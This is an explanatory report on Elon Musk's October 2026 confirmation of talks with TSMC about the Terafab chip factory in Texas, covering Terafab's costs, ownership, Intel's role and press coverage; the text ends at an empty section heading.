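# Musk's October 2026 confirmation of TSMC talks over the Terafab chip factory

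## Terafab, TSMC and Musk before October 2026

Terafab is a chip manufacturing complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. On 3 October 2026, Musk confirmed that he was discussing the project with Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker (Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*, 2026). Four days later, he said that his own companies would build and run the factory. On 15 October, TSMC confirmed the talks and insisted on controlling the factory, according to Chen's *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (2026).

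A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Control of one is worth arguing over because of how chips get made.

### Making chips

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, and each chip starts as a small rectangle on it. Machines deposit, pattern and etch layer upon layer until each rectangle holds billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. A process is the full sequence of manufacturing steps for one generation of chips. For the most advanced chips, it has more than a thousand steps, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026), a Reuters report. Chipmakers label their processes with lengths. A "2-nanometre" process is newer than a "3-nanometre" one and packs transistors more densely, but no part of the chip has to measure two nanometres.

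Few companies design, make, package and test their own chips. Nvidia, for instance, designs processors and pays TSMC to make them, and other firms may then package and test them. A company that makes chips designed by its customers is called a foundry. TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *Musk pressures chipmakers to speed up $25B factory* (2026), which is why so much of the AI industry waits for capacity at the same few factories.

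Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer costs roughly the same to process however many of its chips work, so yield largely determines whether a fab makes money. In the 2-nanometre generation, chipmakers have changed the shape of the transistor so that the gate, which turns the current on and off, wraps all the way round the channel that carries the current instead of covering three sides. TrendForce's *Musk’s Terafab Vision Raises Questions Over TSMC Impact* (2026) reported the view of industry sources that a small deviation at any step can now reduce yield sharply, and that TSMC's real strength is its accumulated records of defects and how to fix them. A new chipmaker can't buy those records. It can buy the machines if it has the money and is willing to wait, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

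The ramp is the period after construction when engineers run wafers, find faults and adjust the process to bring output and yield up to commercial levels. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, explained in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because a fast ramp needs research staff close by. Much of a fab's value therefore lies in its workers' knowledge and habits. The operator, the company whose staff and methods run the fab day to day, has expertise that the building's owner cannot easily replace.

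Advanced packaging joins several finished chips, often with memory, into one working unit. AI processors depend on it, and TrendForce's sources attributed part of the AI chip shortage to a lack of packaging capacity rather than wafers. They thought packaging would be Tesla's easiest way into chipmaking and that starting with a 2-nanometre fab would be extremely hard.

### The launch in Austin

Musk floated the idea of building a chip factory at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, according to capefearadvisors in the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. He launched Terafab on 21 March 2026, with a plant near Tesla's existing Austin site in mind.

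Musk argued that he needed the Terafab because chipmakers were expanding too slowly to meet his companies' future needs for cars, robots and AI. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying. He gave no timetable, but said he would begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin, equipped to make and test any kind of chip, and move to a bigger one later.

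Musk wanted to produce logic chips (the processors) and memory and do advanced packaging on one site, whereas the industry splits these stages among separate companies. The product range, though, would be very narrow. "Terafab will technically be two fabs, each making only one chip design," Musk wrote the next day, in a post that The Nation's *Musk launches Terafab to build chips for cars, robots and space AI* (2026) reproduced. One design would go into cars and humanoid robots, the other into AI data centres in orbit. A fab with a single product would at least avoid the constant switching between customers' products that a foundry has to do.

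Intel joined the project in April. On April 22, Musk told analysts that Tesla would spend roughly $3 billion on a research fab at Giga Texas, its Austin campus, as Bloomberg reported in *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). The fab would make only a few thousand wafers a month and would be used to test new processes. It is easy to confuse with Terafab proper, which matters for the dates discussed later.

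### Grimes County

In a public notice in May, SpaceX named Grimes County, north-west of Houston, as a possible site for the factory. The county's commissioners voted 4–1 on 3 June for a tax abatement for the site, which is near Gibbons Creek Reservoir, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. On 14 July, two rural school districts backed eight agreements that would limit the property value on which SpaceX pays school taxes. Strategic Partnerships put the benefit at about $1.66 billion.

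On 6 August, Governor Greg Abbott officially announced that SpaceX would build a "vertically integrated" fab in the county (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The first phase would bring more than $16.8 billion in capital investment and 3,000 new jobs. The state offered a performance-based grant of $30 million from the Texas Enterprise Fund. The school-tax benefit, which covers all phases until 2046, is about 55 times as large.

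The governor's office gave the facility's size as 100 million square feet, or a little over nine square kilometres. In the same release, Musk described the plan as "combining logic, memory, and advanced packaging all under one roof". The central idea had not changed since March, although the project had moved from Austin and now had a specific site and a state grant.

### What the figures cover

Between March and August, the published cost of Terafab rose from about $20 billion to $119 billion, then fell to $16.8 billion, mostly because the figures covered different things.

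The earliest cost figures, $20 billion and $25 billion, date from the Austin announcement. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Elon Musk Says He's Building the Largest Semiconductor Fab Ever* gave the $25 billion figure for a plant that would start a million wafers a month and rival the whole of TSMC. That figure was never credible for a project of that size, though it might have paid for a first plant. Even TSMC, which already has its fabs, told investors in April that it had spent $101 billion on capital investment in the previous three years and would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 alone.

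SpaceX's own estimate in the May notice was far higher, at least $55 billion and up to $119 billion if it completes additional phases, as Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). The upper figure covers everything SpaceX might one day build in Grimes County, not only clean rooms. The county agreement, which capefearadvisors quotes, also includes gas-fired power plants and AI facilities on the site.

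The governor's $16.8 billion covers only the first of four phases in SpaceX's applications to the state, so it does not necessarily mean the project shrank from the $55 billion in the May notice. The applications forecast taxable property year by year, with the four phases peaking at $10.7 billion, $21.8 billion, $21.8 billion and $17.3 billion. Taxable value is lower than the amount spent because equipment depreciates. In the first phase, the announced investment is about 1.57 times the peak taxable value. At the same ratio, the first two phases would cost about $51 billion and all four about $112 billion, close to the May notice's $55 billion and $119 billion. This rough check assumes that the phases are similar, but it suggests that the August and May figures describe the same plan at different stages of completion, and that SpaceX had not cut it.

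SpaceX has committed to spending much less. capefearadvisors reads the county agreement as requiring $5 billion of investment by the end of 2030, with a tolerance that lowers the minimum to $4.5 billion. SpaceX may also withdraw for any reason on thirty days' notice, at a cost that starts near $10 million and grows as the buildings go up. The job numbers also vary by source: 3,000 in the governor's announcement, 1,800 by the end of 2035 in the county agreement, and 80 in the state applications, where SpaceX promised the legal minimum of ten for each of eight filings.

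Terafab's headline output figures are goals, and no one has set a date for reaching them. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, defined Terafab as a chipmaking effort meant, in the long term, to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. A terawatt is a trillion watts, and here it refers to the electrical power a year's worth of chips would draw if they were all switched on together. A very large AI data centre draws about a gigawatt, so the goal amounts to filling a thousand of them every year. Musk wanted most of that hardware in space. In March he spoke of chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts a year on Earth and for a terawatt in orbit.

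Musk's goal of a million wafers a month does not obviously describe the same factory as his goal of a terawatt a year. Twelve million wafers a year would each have to yield about 83 kilowatts' worth of working chips to reach a terawatt. According to Manufacturing Business Technology, a plant of that size would match TSMC. But analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated that a terawatt a year would take capacity equal to everything now installed in the world, and several times the existing capacity for the relevant kind of AI chip. Tiger Brokers' *Musk's 'Trillion-Wafer Fab' Vision Highlights AI Chip Supply Crunch* reproduced a passage in which they called building it "almost impractical". As outsiders, the analysts had to guess at the chips, and a design that packs more power into less silicon would lower their estimate. Still, Musk has endorsed one goal that implies a factory as big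 as TSMC and another that implies one as big as the whole industry.

Before the launch, Lin (2026) reported in *From TSMC’s Gigafab Ecosystem to the Tesla Terafab Vision* that Musk wanted up to 200 billion chips a year. Spread over twelve million standard wafers, that would be nearly 17,000 chips per wafer, each about two millimetres on each side. Processors for AI data centres have more than a hundred times that area. The figure may include small components, or it may have been an exaggeration. In either case, it does not show what the Texas site would make.

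### One owner's companies, in law

News reports in March 2026 described Terafab as a joint venture of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, Musk's AI company, but SpaceX had already acquired xAI, effective 2 February 2026. xAI had itself taken over the social network X in March 2025, so both were part of SpaceX when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. An agreement to supply chips to SpaceX can therefore cover xAI's needs without a separate agreement with xAI.

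Tesla is a separate company with its own shareholders. It owns less than 1 percent of SpaceX, a stake that began as a $2 billion investment in xAI, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). Musk is chief executive of both companies. SpaceX told investors to expect him to hold about 82.4 percent of its votes after the share sale. His share at Tesla is about 20 percent, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry. He can therefore commit SpaceX more or less alone, but at Tesla he needs the support of other shareholders, particularly for a deal with another of his own companies.

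SpaceX and Tesla have not agreed on much about Terafab. In the May version of its prospectus, SpaceX described "a general framework for the future development of Terafab" that left timelines, milestones and spending to later negotiation. Financial terms and intellectual property rights were also unsettled, and SpaceX warned that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project". In Texas, the applicant for the tax agreements is TeraFab AI, LLC, whose only parent is SpaceX, although the application names Tesla among the companies leading the work. So although Musk says "we" when he talks about Terafab, SpaceX has the land, permits and tax agreements, while Tesla's part depends on a framework that either side can leave.

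A merger would end the distinction between SpaceX and Tesla. Musk told analysts on 20 October that combining the companies would be "a good idea", and both had formed special committees to study it, according to the news report *Musk wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). His reasons included closer cooperation on chip design, Rao and Hoffman wrote in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (2026). But his remarks came after the exchange with TSMC, and directors were still negotiating in late November, so TSMC was dealing with two companies throughout October.

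### A supplier and a very large customer

TSMC already had both as customers. According to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Elon Musk*, it was to make Tesla's AI5 chip alongside Samsung, one of its main foundry rivals. Samsung also had an eight-year agreement to supply Tesla with 2-nanometre wafers, worth $16.5 billion according to SemiWiki's *Elon Musk Needs to Put His Fab Money Where his Mouth is!*. The contract's value is slightly less than the cost of Terafab's first phase.

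On TSMC's earnings call of 16 April, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked Wei what he thought of Terafab and how he planned to win this customer back. Wei replied that "they are still our customers". He said there were "no shortcuts" for a newcomer, and that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. A foundry also needs leading technology, excellent manufacturing and its customers' trust, he said.

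Hariharan pressed Wei on whether customers were looking elsewhere because capacity was tight. Wei did not deny it. He repeated how long a fab takes to build, said that capacity was "very tight", and pointed to the new fabs that TSMC was building. Earlier in the call he had said that TSMC does not "play favorites" among customers when supply runs short. That policy is reassuring for most customers, but it means that one who wants several times his present share cannot get priority by asking for it.

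Musk answered the next day, 17 April (Internet Info Agency, 2026). He said that SpaceX and Tesla had always been important customers of TSMC and were not competitors in the usual sense. He added that he would not need Terafab if TSMC could make the "staggeringly" large number of chips his companies required, as Mujtaba reported in *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist if the Foundry*. Both Musk and Wei thought that advanced chips were scarce and would stay scarce for some time, but Wei expected TSMC's customers to wait while it built more, whereas Musk did not expect TSMC ever to build enough.

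Wei was terser in the summer, when he told TSMC's shareholders, "I would say only 'good luck' on Elon Musk's terafab," and added that it would take a long time, according to KrASIA. He was speaking on 4 June, the day after the Grimes County vote, in reply to a question about a plant that would make a million wafers a month. That was the most ambitious version of the plan, so we can infer little from the remark about his view of a smaller plant.

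Samsung had suggested that Tesla take more capacity at the fab Samsung was building in Taylor, Texas, instead of setting up its own, according to a Bloomberg report that TrendForce relayed in *TSMC on Terafab* (2026). The offer was attractive because Taylor was already under construction and Samsung would provide the process and staff. But it would have left Musk dependent on a foundry, and the premise of Terafab's launch in March was that foundries could not keep up. SpaceX told prospective investors that it expected to keep buying a large part of its chips from outside suppliers, so taking more capacity from Samsung did not rule out building Terafab.

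Some observers suspected that Terafab was a bargaining move. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk*, a newsletter piece of 16 April, raised the possibility that it was a feint to make TSMC expand faster, and TrendForce's sources had said in March that even an unfinished Terafab could give Tesla leverage over its suppliers. SpaceX has since signed a county agreement and secured state support, which is more trouble than a pure bluff would need. But the agreement is cheap to leave in its early years, so SpaceX could have done everything it did up to August whether it meant to build the factory or only wanted better terms from TSMC.

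### Wei's rule and the 2029 target

According to reports in April, Musk hoped to start production in 2029. The table tests that date by applying Wei's figures to a fab begun in December 2026 and, since SpaceX may start later, to one begun in mid-2027.

| Construction begins | Fab complete, after 2–3 years | Ramp complete, after 1–2 years more |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2028 to December 2029 | December 2029 to December 2031 |
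| Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | Mid-2030 to mid-2032 |

A start in late 2026 would make first wafers possible in 2029. Commercial output that year would be possible only at the very end, and only if every step took the shortest time in Wei's range. A six-month delay would make even first wafers in 2029 doubtful.

Mujtaba described a modest trial run in 2029 of 3,000 wafers a month, or 0.3 percent of a million, to grow as the process and yields improve. A few days later, Musk announced about the same output for Tesla's research fab in Austin. Both reports of the 2029 date also came out before SpaceX had publicly named Grimes County. The target may well be for the research fab, and the April reports do not establish 2029 as the opening date of the Grimes County complex.

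SpaceX's tax forecast is the better evidence for Grimes County itself. It puts taxable property on the site at $40 million in 2026, $176 million in 2027 and $4.2 billion in 2028, with the first phase peaking at $10.7 billion in 2029. Machinery is the expensive part of a fab, so these figures suggest that equipment will arrive mainly in 2028 and 2029, with some trial production perhaps in 2029 and a ramp after that. The remaining phases peak in 2032, 2035 and 2037, so on SpaceX's own schedule output would not approach a million wafers a month until the second half of the 2030s.

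TSMC's record supports Wei's rule, although as a competitor he had reason to make the business sound difficult. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, at least fourteen months later, even though it had been running the process in Taiwan since 2022. Musk's admirers can point to SpaceX's rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service, which experts had also thought out of reach. He may put up a building faster than TSMC does, but he has no background in making semiconductors, as Fortune remarked. His companies would also have to learn or license a process that TSMC already has. An experienced partner could save them time mainly in the ramp to volume production, by sending in its own people and methods.

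## The report of 3 October and Musk's reply

On Saturday 3 October 2026, Tim Culpan reported that TSMC was exploring whether to become such a partner. In *馬斯克證實與台積電商討Terafab晶圓廠合作 外媒分析可能方案*, 顏 (2026) describes Culpan as an independent technology journalist who runs Culpium, the newsletter that had suggested in April that Terafab might be a feint. News sites in China and Taiwan soon picked up his exclusive. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published a short item, *传台积电探索与埃隆·马斯克旗下Terafab合作事宜* (2026), at 11:06 a.m. Beijing time, when it was still Friday night in Texas.

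The sites that repeated the story treated it as a leak and identified no source at either company. Musk's reply soon confirmed its central claim, that the two sides were talking, but Culpan's report remained the only source for the details.

### Who would own the fab

Summaries of the story described TSMC's role in two ways. *傳台積電攜手馬斯克赴德州建廠 陸行之揭關鍵* (曾, 2026), a news story from Taiwan, said TSMC was weighing whether to help Terafab run fabs in Texas. 钛媒体's *马斯克回应台积电或参与Terafab项目*, a Chinese news brief, said TSMC was considering Terafab as a major customer for a future TSMC fab in the state. The two accounts differ on whether Musk's companies or TSMC would own the factory.

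Culpan's report seems to support both summaries, because it described two possible arrangements. 东方财富网's *马斯克回应！Terafab与台积电谈上了 此前已牵手英特尔* (2026), which came from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, gives the fullest account of them. "Major customer" is a fair summary of the arrangement given as most likely, in which TSMC would own and operate a new fab, and Terafab would take a stake in it, guarantee to buy its chips over the long term, or do both. "Help run" fits the alternative, in which Terafab would hold a majority of the fab, while TSMC would put in less money and supply technology and operating experience.

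Calling Terafab a customer is slightly odd, since it is supposed to be a chip factory itself and the actual buyers would be Musk's companies. Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026), which relayed a report by the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, named SpaceX as the investor and buyer in one option and as the majority owner in the other. That hardly conflicts with the Chinese account, because SpaceX is the only parent of the Terafab company in Texas. But Tesla's role remains as unsettled as it was in SpaceX's prospectus.

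A fab that TSMC owned and ran would suit its usual way of working. 東森美洲電視's *台積電幫蓋Terafab？* (2026), a report from a Chinese-language broadcaster in the United States, compared the idea to JASM, TSMC's subsidiary in Japan, where Sony and other companies hold minority stakes. If SpaceX bought a stake, it would share the construction cost. A purchase guarantee would cost Musk little at first, but it would protect TSMC from an idle fab if his cars, robots and orbital data centres needed fewer chips than he expects. Because Musk would be helping to pay for extra capacity, either arrangement could also get him more chips without TSMC giving him priority over other customers in a shortage, which Wei has refused to do.

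The same broadcaster called the alternative extremely rare for TSMC. TSMC would risk less capital, but it would have to take its process, and at least some of its knowledge of defects, into a fab that another company controlled. These accounts also didn't settle who would run the fab day to day. TSMC could supply "operating experience" by sending advisers to help SpaceX's staff, or it could operate the fab under contract. Musk and Wei disagreed publicly about this before mid-October.

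In reported comments, semiconductor analyst Lu Hsing-chih said that a fab built with TSMC's money and technology would be a new TSMC fab, not really Musk's Terafab. TSMC would control the technology and the output, Musk could not inspect the fab whenever he liked, and SpaceX and Tesla would simply be customers. Lu was assuming that TSMC would pay for the fab. A customer with a stake and years of reserved output would have more influence than an ordinary one, but still not control.

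Lu also thought that Musk seemed to have given up on building a fab alone, and wondered whether he had announced Terafab so loudly to force TSMC to take part. Lu thought TSMC does not scare easily, so something else must have drawn it in, perhaps attractive terms or pressure from President Trump. Lu was raising questions more than reporting findings. The talks are consistent with Terafab being a bargaining move, but equally consistent with Musk wanting the factory and lacking people who know how to run one.

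It is also unclear how seriously either arrangement was being considered. Times of Oman described both as options under discussion, whereas the headline of 顏's article presented them as foreign media's analysis of what a deal might look like. Culpan's own analysis would show only what an informed observer thought plausible. If a negotiator described the arrangements to him, they would be evidence of what TSMC was prepared to consider, which would be far more revealing in the case of a fab that SpaceX controlled.

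### "Just discussions"

Musk replied on X, "Just discussions, but something may come of it" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). According to 曾, Musk was replying to another user's post about the rumour.

Musk probably posted his reply between 10:24 p.m. on Friday and 7:51 a.m. on Saturday, Texas time. IT之家 last updated its item at 11:24 a.m. in Beijing without mentioning a reply, and 东方财富网 reported it at 8:51 p.m. Zhang dates the reply to 3 October, which in Texas would mean after midnight.

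With those eight words, Musk confirmed the talks and implied that they had not yet produced an agreement. He said "something may come of it" but did not indicate how likely he thought a deal was. He did not say what form a deal might take or where the fab would stand, leaving open whether TSMC would come to Grimes County or build somewhere else in Texas and sell him the chips. He also named no process, so it was unclear whether TSMC would bring its newest technology or an older generation. He mentioned no money or date and did not say which of his companies was talking to TSMC.

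The reply is also hard to interpret without the post above it. Depending on the post, "just discussions" could sound like an admission of talks about TSMC helping to run Terafab's fabs, or could seem to confirm a quite different plan for Terafab to become TSMC's customer. 曾 presented the reply as confirming talks about the rumour that TSMC would help run fabs, while 钛媒体 set it after the customer version. But Musk could acknowledge talks without accepting everything the post said about them. His reply did not have to mean that he agreed to let TSMC run Terafab, and four days later he said that his own companies would do so.

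Musk stood to gain from the publicity, since the prospect of a TSMC deal might help him bargain with Samsung or Intel. That is a reason to be careful with his remark that "something may come of it", but not much of a reason to doubt the talks themselves, which TSMC confirmed on 15 October.

### From a reply to a headline

Most outlets reported that Musk had "confirmed" something, and whether that was accurate depends on what they said he confirmed. Shilov's headline for Tom's Hardware began "Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration". Read strictly, this is fair, because Musk confirmed the discussions and Culpan had reported that they were about a collaboration. A hurried reader could still think that the collaboration existed. Zhang was more careful, writing that Musk "acknowledged discussions".

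Other versions added more to Musk's reply. *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*, from the data-centre trade publication DCD, named a company that Musk had not. The table compares several versions with the eight words he wrote.

| Source | How it rendered Musk's reply | What the wording added |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov | He confirmed discussions about a "chipmaking collaboration" | The subject of the talks |
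| DCD | He confirmed discussions "between SpaceX and TSMC" | Which of his companies was involved |
| Times of Oman | He said the talks were "still at an early stage" | How far the talks had gone |
| 钛媒体 | Only at the discussion stage, but there may be progress | A suggestion that the talks would move forward |
| 東森美洲電視 | He confirmed talks, and the two might run a fab together in Texas | Joint operation and a location |

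Some of these additions are harmless. SpaceX holds the land and permits, so it was the obvious party to any talks about the site. "Early stage" is a guess, because companies can hold "just discussions" for a year. The Chinese wording is a reasonable translation, though "progress" is a little more hopeful than "something may come of it".

The broadcaster's version is the most misleading. It reported in one sentence that Musk had personally confirmed the talks and that the two sides might operate a fab together in Texas, as though he had vouched for both, but the claim about a joint fab came from the rumour. Many of the other stories can mislead readers in the same way, though less severely, because they describe Culpan's report and then Musk's reply, which makes him appear to endorse the whole report.

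News outlets were also reporting that TSMC might build a large manufacturing campus in Texas, and DCD presented Musk's confirmation as following those reports. 东方财富网 cited unnamed people who linked the campus to Terafab. In his reply, Musk did not confirm the campus or its link to Terafab. TSMC could have been considering a campus mainly for its other American customers while it talked to Musk about something smaller.

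### Intel and exclusive supply

In the rest of the Tom's Hardware headline, Shilov added as context that Intel was the "only other named partner" and that Terafab would make chips only for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Musk said neither in his reply.

Intel had joined Terafab in April, so Musk did not need to announce it again. IT之家 had already mentioned Intel's involvement that morning as its own background, in a story that did not include Musk's reply. Zhang later cited a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator for Intel's role, and quoted the October post separately.

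Shilov's phrase "only other named partner" wrongly implies that TSMC was also a partner. Musk had acknowledged only that the two sides were talking. Intel had publicly joined the project, but TSMC had not, and as of 3 October it had not even said that it was interested.

Two days later, 東森美洲電視 reported a similar claim about exclusive supply, saying that TSMC might build and run the fab to make custom chips solely for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. It presented this as hearsay and did not attribute it to Musk. xAI had been part of SpaceX since February, so the three names refer to two companies. Nothing in Musk's October reply indicates whether Terafab would sell chips to anyone else.

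### TSMC's silence

Shilov's subheading, "Musk confirms the talks, TSMC remains silent," appeared at 14:50 UTC on 3 October, which was 10:50 on a Saturday night in Taiwan, so the lack of a statement meant very little. But TSMC stayed silent through the following week. Chen described TSMC's confirmation on 15 October as the first public acknowledgment of the talks, which must mean the first from TSMC, since Musk had acknowledged them twelve days earlier.

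TSMC's silence was not a denial, and it may not have been a tactic, since listed companies tend to say little just before they publish results and TSMC's earnings call was due on 15 October. But it left Musk as the only party speaking on the record, so the press had no TSMC statement to compare with his or with Culpan's two arrangements.

Some outlets used older remarks by Wei in their coverage. 東森美洲電視 reported that he had wished Musk luck at the shareholders' meeting in June. Times of Oman was less clear about when Wei had spoken. On 5 October it reported that he "said" the time needed to build and expand a fab could be a key consideration as the companies discussed the project. The construction and ramp times it gave match Wei's answer on the April earnings call, nearly six months earlier, so he was almost certainly not commenting on the October talks.

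## Intel's role and the companies Terafab would supply

Intel had been part of Terafab for six months when Musk confirmed the TSMC talks. It was the only company not run by Musk that had publicly joined, which is why Shilov called it the "only other named partner." Intel and SpaceX had published very little about what Intel would do, and neither had disclosed a contract.

### What Intel announced

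Intel announced in a post on X on 7 April 2026 that it was joining Terafab to "help refactor silicon fab technology". It added that its ability to design, make and package very powerful chips at scale would speed up Terafab's progress towards a terawatt a year, according to Engadget's *Intel gets on board with Musk's Terafab project*. Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does, so Intel presumably meant finding simpler ways to make the same chips. SpaceX welcomed Intel in its own post, reproduced in techsoda's *Terafab Partnership*. Neither company mentioned money, ownership, a manufacturing process or who would run the fab.

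Intel's shares still rose nearly 3 percent on the news, Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters in *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab AI chip project*.

Some news outlets described a much larger role for Intel than the company had claimed. The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk's Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026) called Intel the "primary foundry partner" and said it had found the big customer it needed. Engadget thought it made sense for Musk's companies to let Intel build Terafab. Intel had said only that it would help, and had not announced that it would make chips for Musk's companies to buy, as a foundry would.

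Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was enthusiastic but no more specific on the company's earnings call later that month. In his prepared remarks (*1Q2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), he described a partnership "to support Terafab" and said that he and Musk both believed chip supply was falling behind demand. He said Intel was excited to "explore" unconventional ways of making manufacturing more efficient. That sounds like joint research, which could produce a manufacturing process for Terafab or very little. Intel's earnings release of 23 April called Intel a "strategic partner". According to capefearadvisors, that line was all Intel had told the US securities regulator about Terafab by early July.

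SpaceX described Intel's role on 1 June in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company said it expected Intel to help Terafab grow by contributing its knowledge of designing, making and packaging "ultra-high performance chips". This is the fullest official description of Intel's role, but the wording is almost the same as in Intel's April post. SpaceX seems to have adapted that post for investors, so the filing is weak evidence that the two companies had agreed on anything more since then.

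Intel's expertise could mean licensing a process to SpaceX, lending it engineers, packaging chips made by someone else, or only giving advice. Intel would earn very different amounts from each.

### What binds Intel

Very little seems to bind Intel to the project. The general framework in SpaceX's prospectus is an agreement with Tesla that left projects, timelines and spending to later talks. SpaceX did not describe Intel as a party to it. Intel was free to leave, and SpaceX warned investors that it might never sign definitive agreements.

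US rules require a company to file its material contracts with its prospectus. capefearadvisors found no Terafab framework among the contracts SpaceX filed, and concluded that SpaceX did not regard the framework as a material definitive agreement. Intel and SpaceX may have signed something smaller that they did not have to publish, such as a confidentiality or research agreement.

The newsletter also treated Intel's absence from SpaceX's Texas tax applications and a note to its audited accounts as significant. In the applications, SpaceX's subsidiary described a consortium of "affiliated" companies and named Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The note lists Tesla as the only collaborator on Terafab. I would not expect either to mention Intel, however large its role, because Intel is not affiliated with Musk's companies and the note covers dealings with related parties.

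Some evidence suggests that Intel was involved in the plans for Grimes County as well as in Tesla's research fab in Austin. On 25 June, the county asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold its communications with SpaceX, Tesla and Intel from a local broadcaster. Intel's discussions with the county are not public.

### Who linked 14A to Terafab

People associate Terafab with Intel's 14A process, the next generation after 18A. The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so 14A is Intel's name for a 1.4-nanometre process.

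Musk himself linked Terafab to Intel's 14A process. He told analysts on Tesla's 22 April earnings call that 14A "will be probably fairly mature" by the time Terafab scales up, according to the Reuters report reposted as *Musk Warns of Likely SpaceX Chip Shortage, Aims to Make GPUs In-House*. capefearadvisors was more definite, writing that Musk had said the fab would run 14A. Reuters said it was unclear whether Intel or Musk's companies would handle the manufacturing technology inside the plant.

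On Intel's own call, Tan said that Intel had decided to make more of its own future products on 14A, and shortly afterwards he turned to Musk and Terafab, according to AllMind's *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Anyone who had heard Musk the day before could easily have connected the two, but Tan named no process when he talked about Terafab.

By October, reporters were treating the link between Terafab and Intel's 14A process as settled. 田 (2026), in *AI算力硬合作，马斯克还是更相信中国制造*, wrote that Intel planned to provide 14A to Terafab. The headline of Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, said Intel had reaffirmed a "14A node deal". Intel had announced no such deal in April. The public basis for the "deal" is Musk's forecast, though Intel may well intend to offer 14A, since Musk would be a large and valuable customer.

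Intel's 14A process was also unfinished. Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit in October, according to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). A design kit contains the rules and models engineers need to lay out a chip for a particular process, and they normally wait for version 1.0 before committing to a final design. Intel did not identify any new outside customer for high-volume 14A production in its third-quarter earnings release.

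There is a good argument that Musk needs Intel's process if he wants to own a fab. capefearadvisors reasoned in July that SpaceX already had the land, water and tax agreements, but lacked machines, a process and people who knew how to run it. It could order the machines from ASML. TSMC and Samsung don't license their processes, but Intel is willing to, and only Intel's staff have experience with its process. Tesla had begun to hire them. On 30 June it hired Gary Jiang as "Director, Terafab". He had spent seventeen years in manufacturing at Intel, where he had run tool installation and the ramp for 18A.

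The newsletter assumed that TSMC would only sell Musk wafers. If TSMC were willing to run a fab for him in Texas, he would have another way to get a manufacturing process and a trained workforce, but he would give up much of the control that made owning a fab attractive.

### Tan's assurance in October

That possibility worried Intel's investors. Its shares fell by as much as 3.9 percent after Musk confirmed the TSMC talks, according to *股价承压之际，英特尔确认推进马斯克“Terafab”芯片计划* (李, 2026). But they closed barely lower on 5 October, the first trading day after his post, and were still up 20 percent on the month, according to *TSMC Terafab Talks Rattle Intel, But Shares Recover Fast* (Holloway, 2026). Investors may have decided that the talks were little threat to Intel, or may never have expected much revenue from Terafab.

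Tan responded on Wednesday 7 October, telling Bloomberg in Tokyo that Intel would continue to take part in Terafab. He spoke before an event for Intel's fiftieth anniversary in Japan. A Chinese account of the interview, *马斯克超级芯片工厂“移情”台积电？英特尔CEO陈立武回应* (箫, 2026), calls Intel a development partner, which is closer to Intel's own words than "foundry partner". In this account, Tan did not mention 14A or say what Intel would do if TSMC joined.

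Tan's statement shows that Intel had not left the project and that he was willing to say so publicly while Musk was talking to Intel's biggest rival. It is weaker evidence of whether Musk still wanted Intel to provide the main process, because it would be true even if Intel stayed only as a packaging supplier or research partner.

Three weeks later, on its third-quarter earnings call of 29 October, Intel mainly discussed its failure to make enough chips. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reported that Tan blamed the yield and production time of the Intel 3 process, a shortage of materials for its advanced packaging, and an explosion that had killed two workers at a plant in Israel. Neither Martin's account of the call nor Blackwood's article on the results mentions Terafab. A new agreement with Musk would have been news, though a passing remark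 could have gone unreported.

Intel's shortages matter for Terafab because the project would draw on the same people and skills. Tan needs engineers who are good at raising yields for his own fabs. But Intel also badly needs outside customers for its manufacturing. Its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the quarter, but Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company's total, so most of the foundry's work was evidently for Intel itself.

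### Where "exclusive supply" came from

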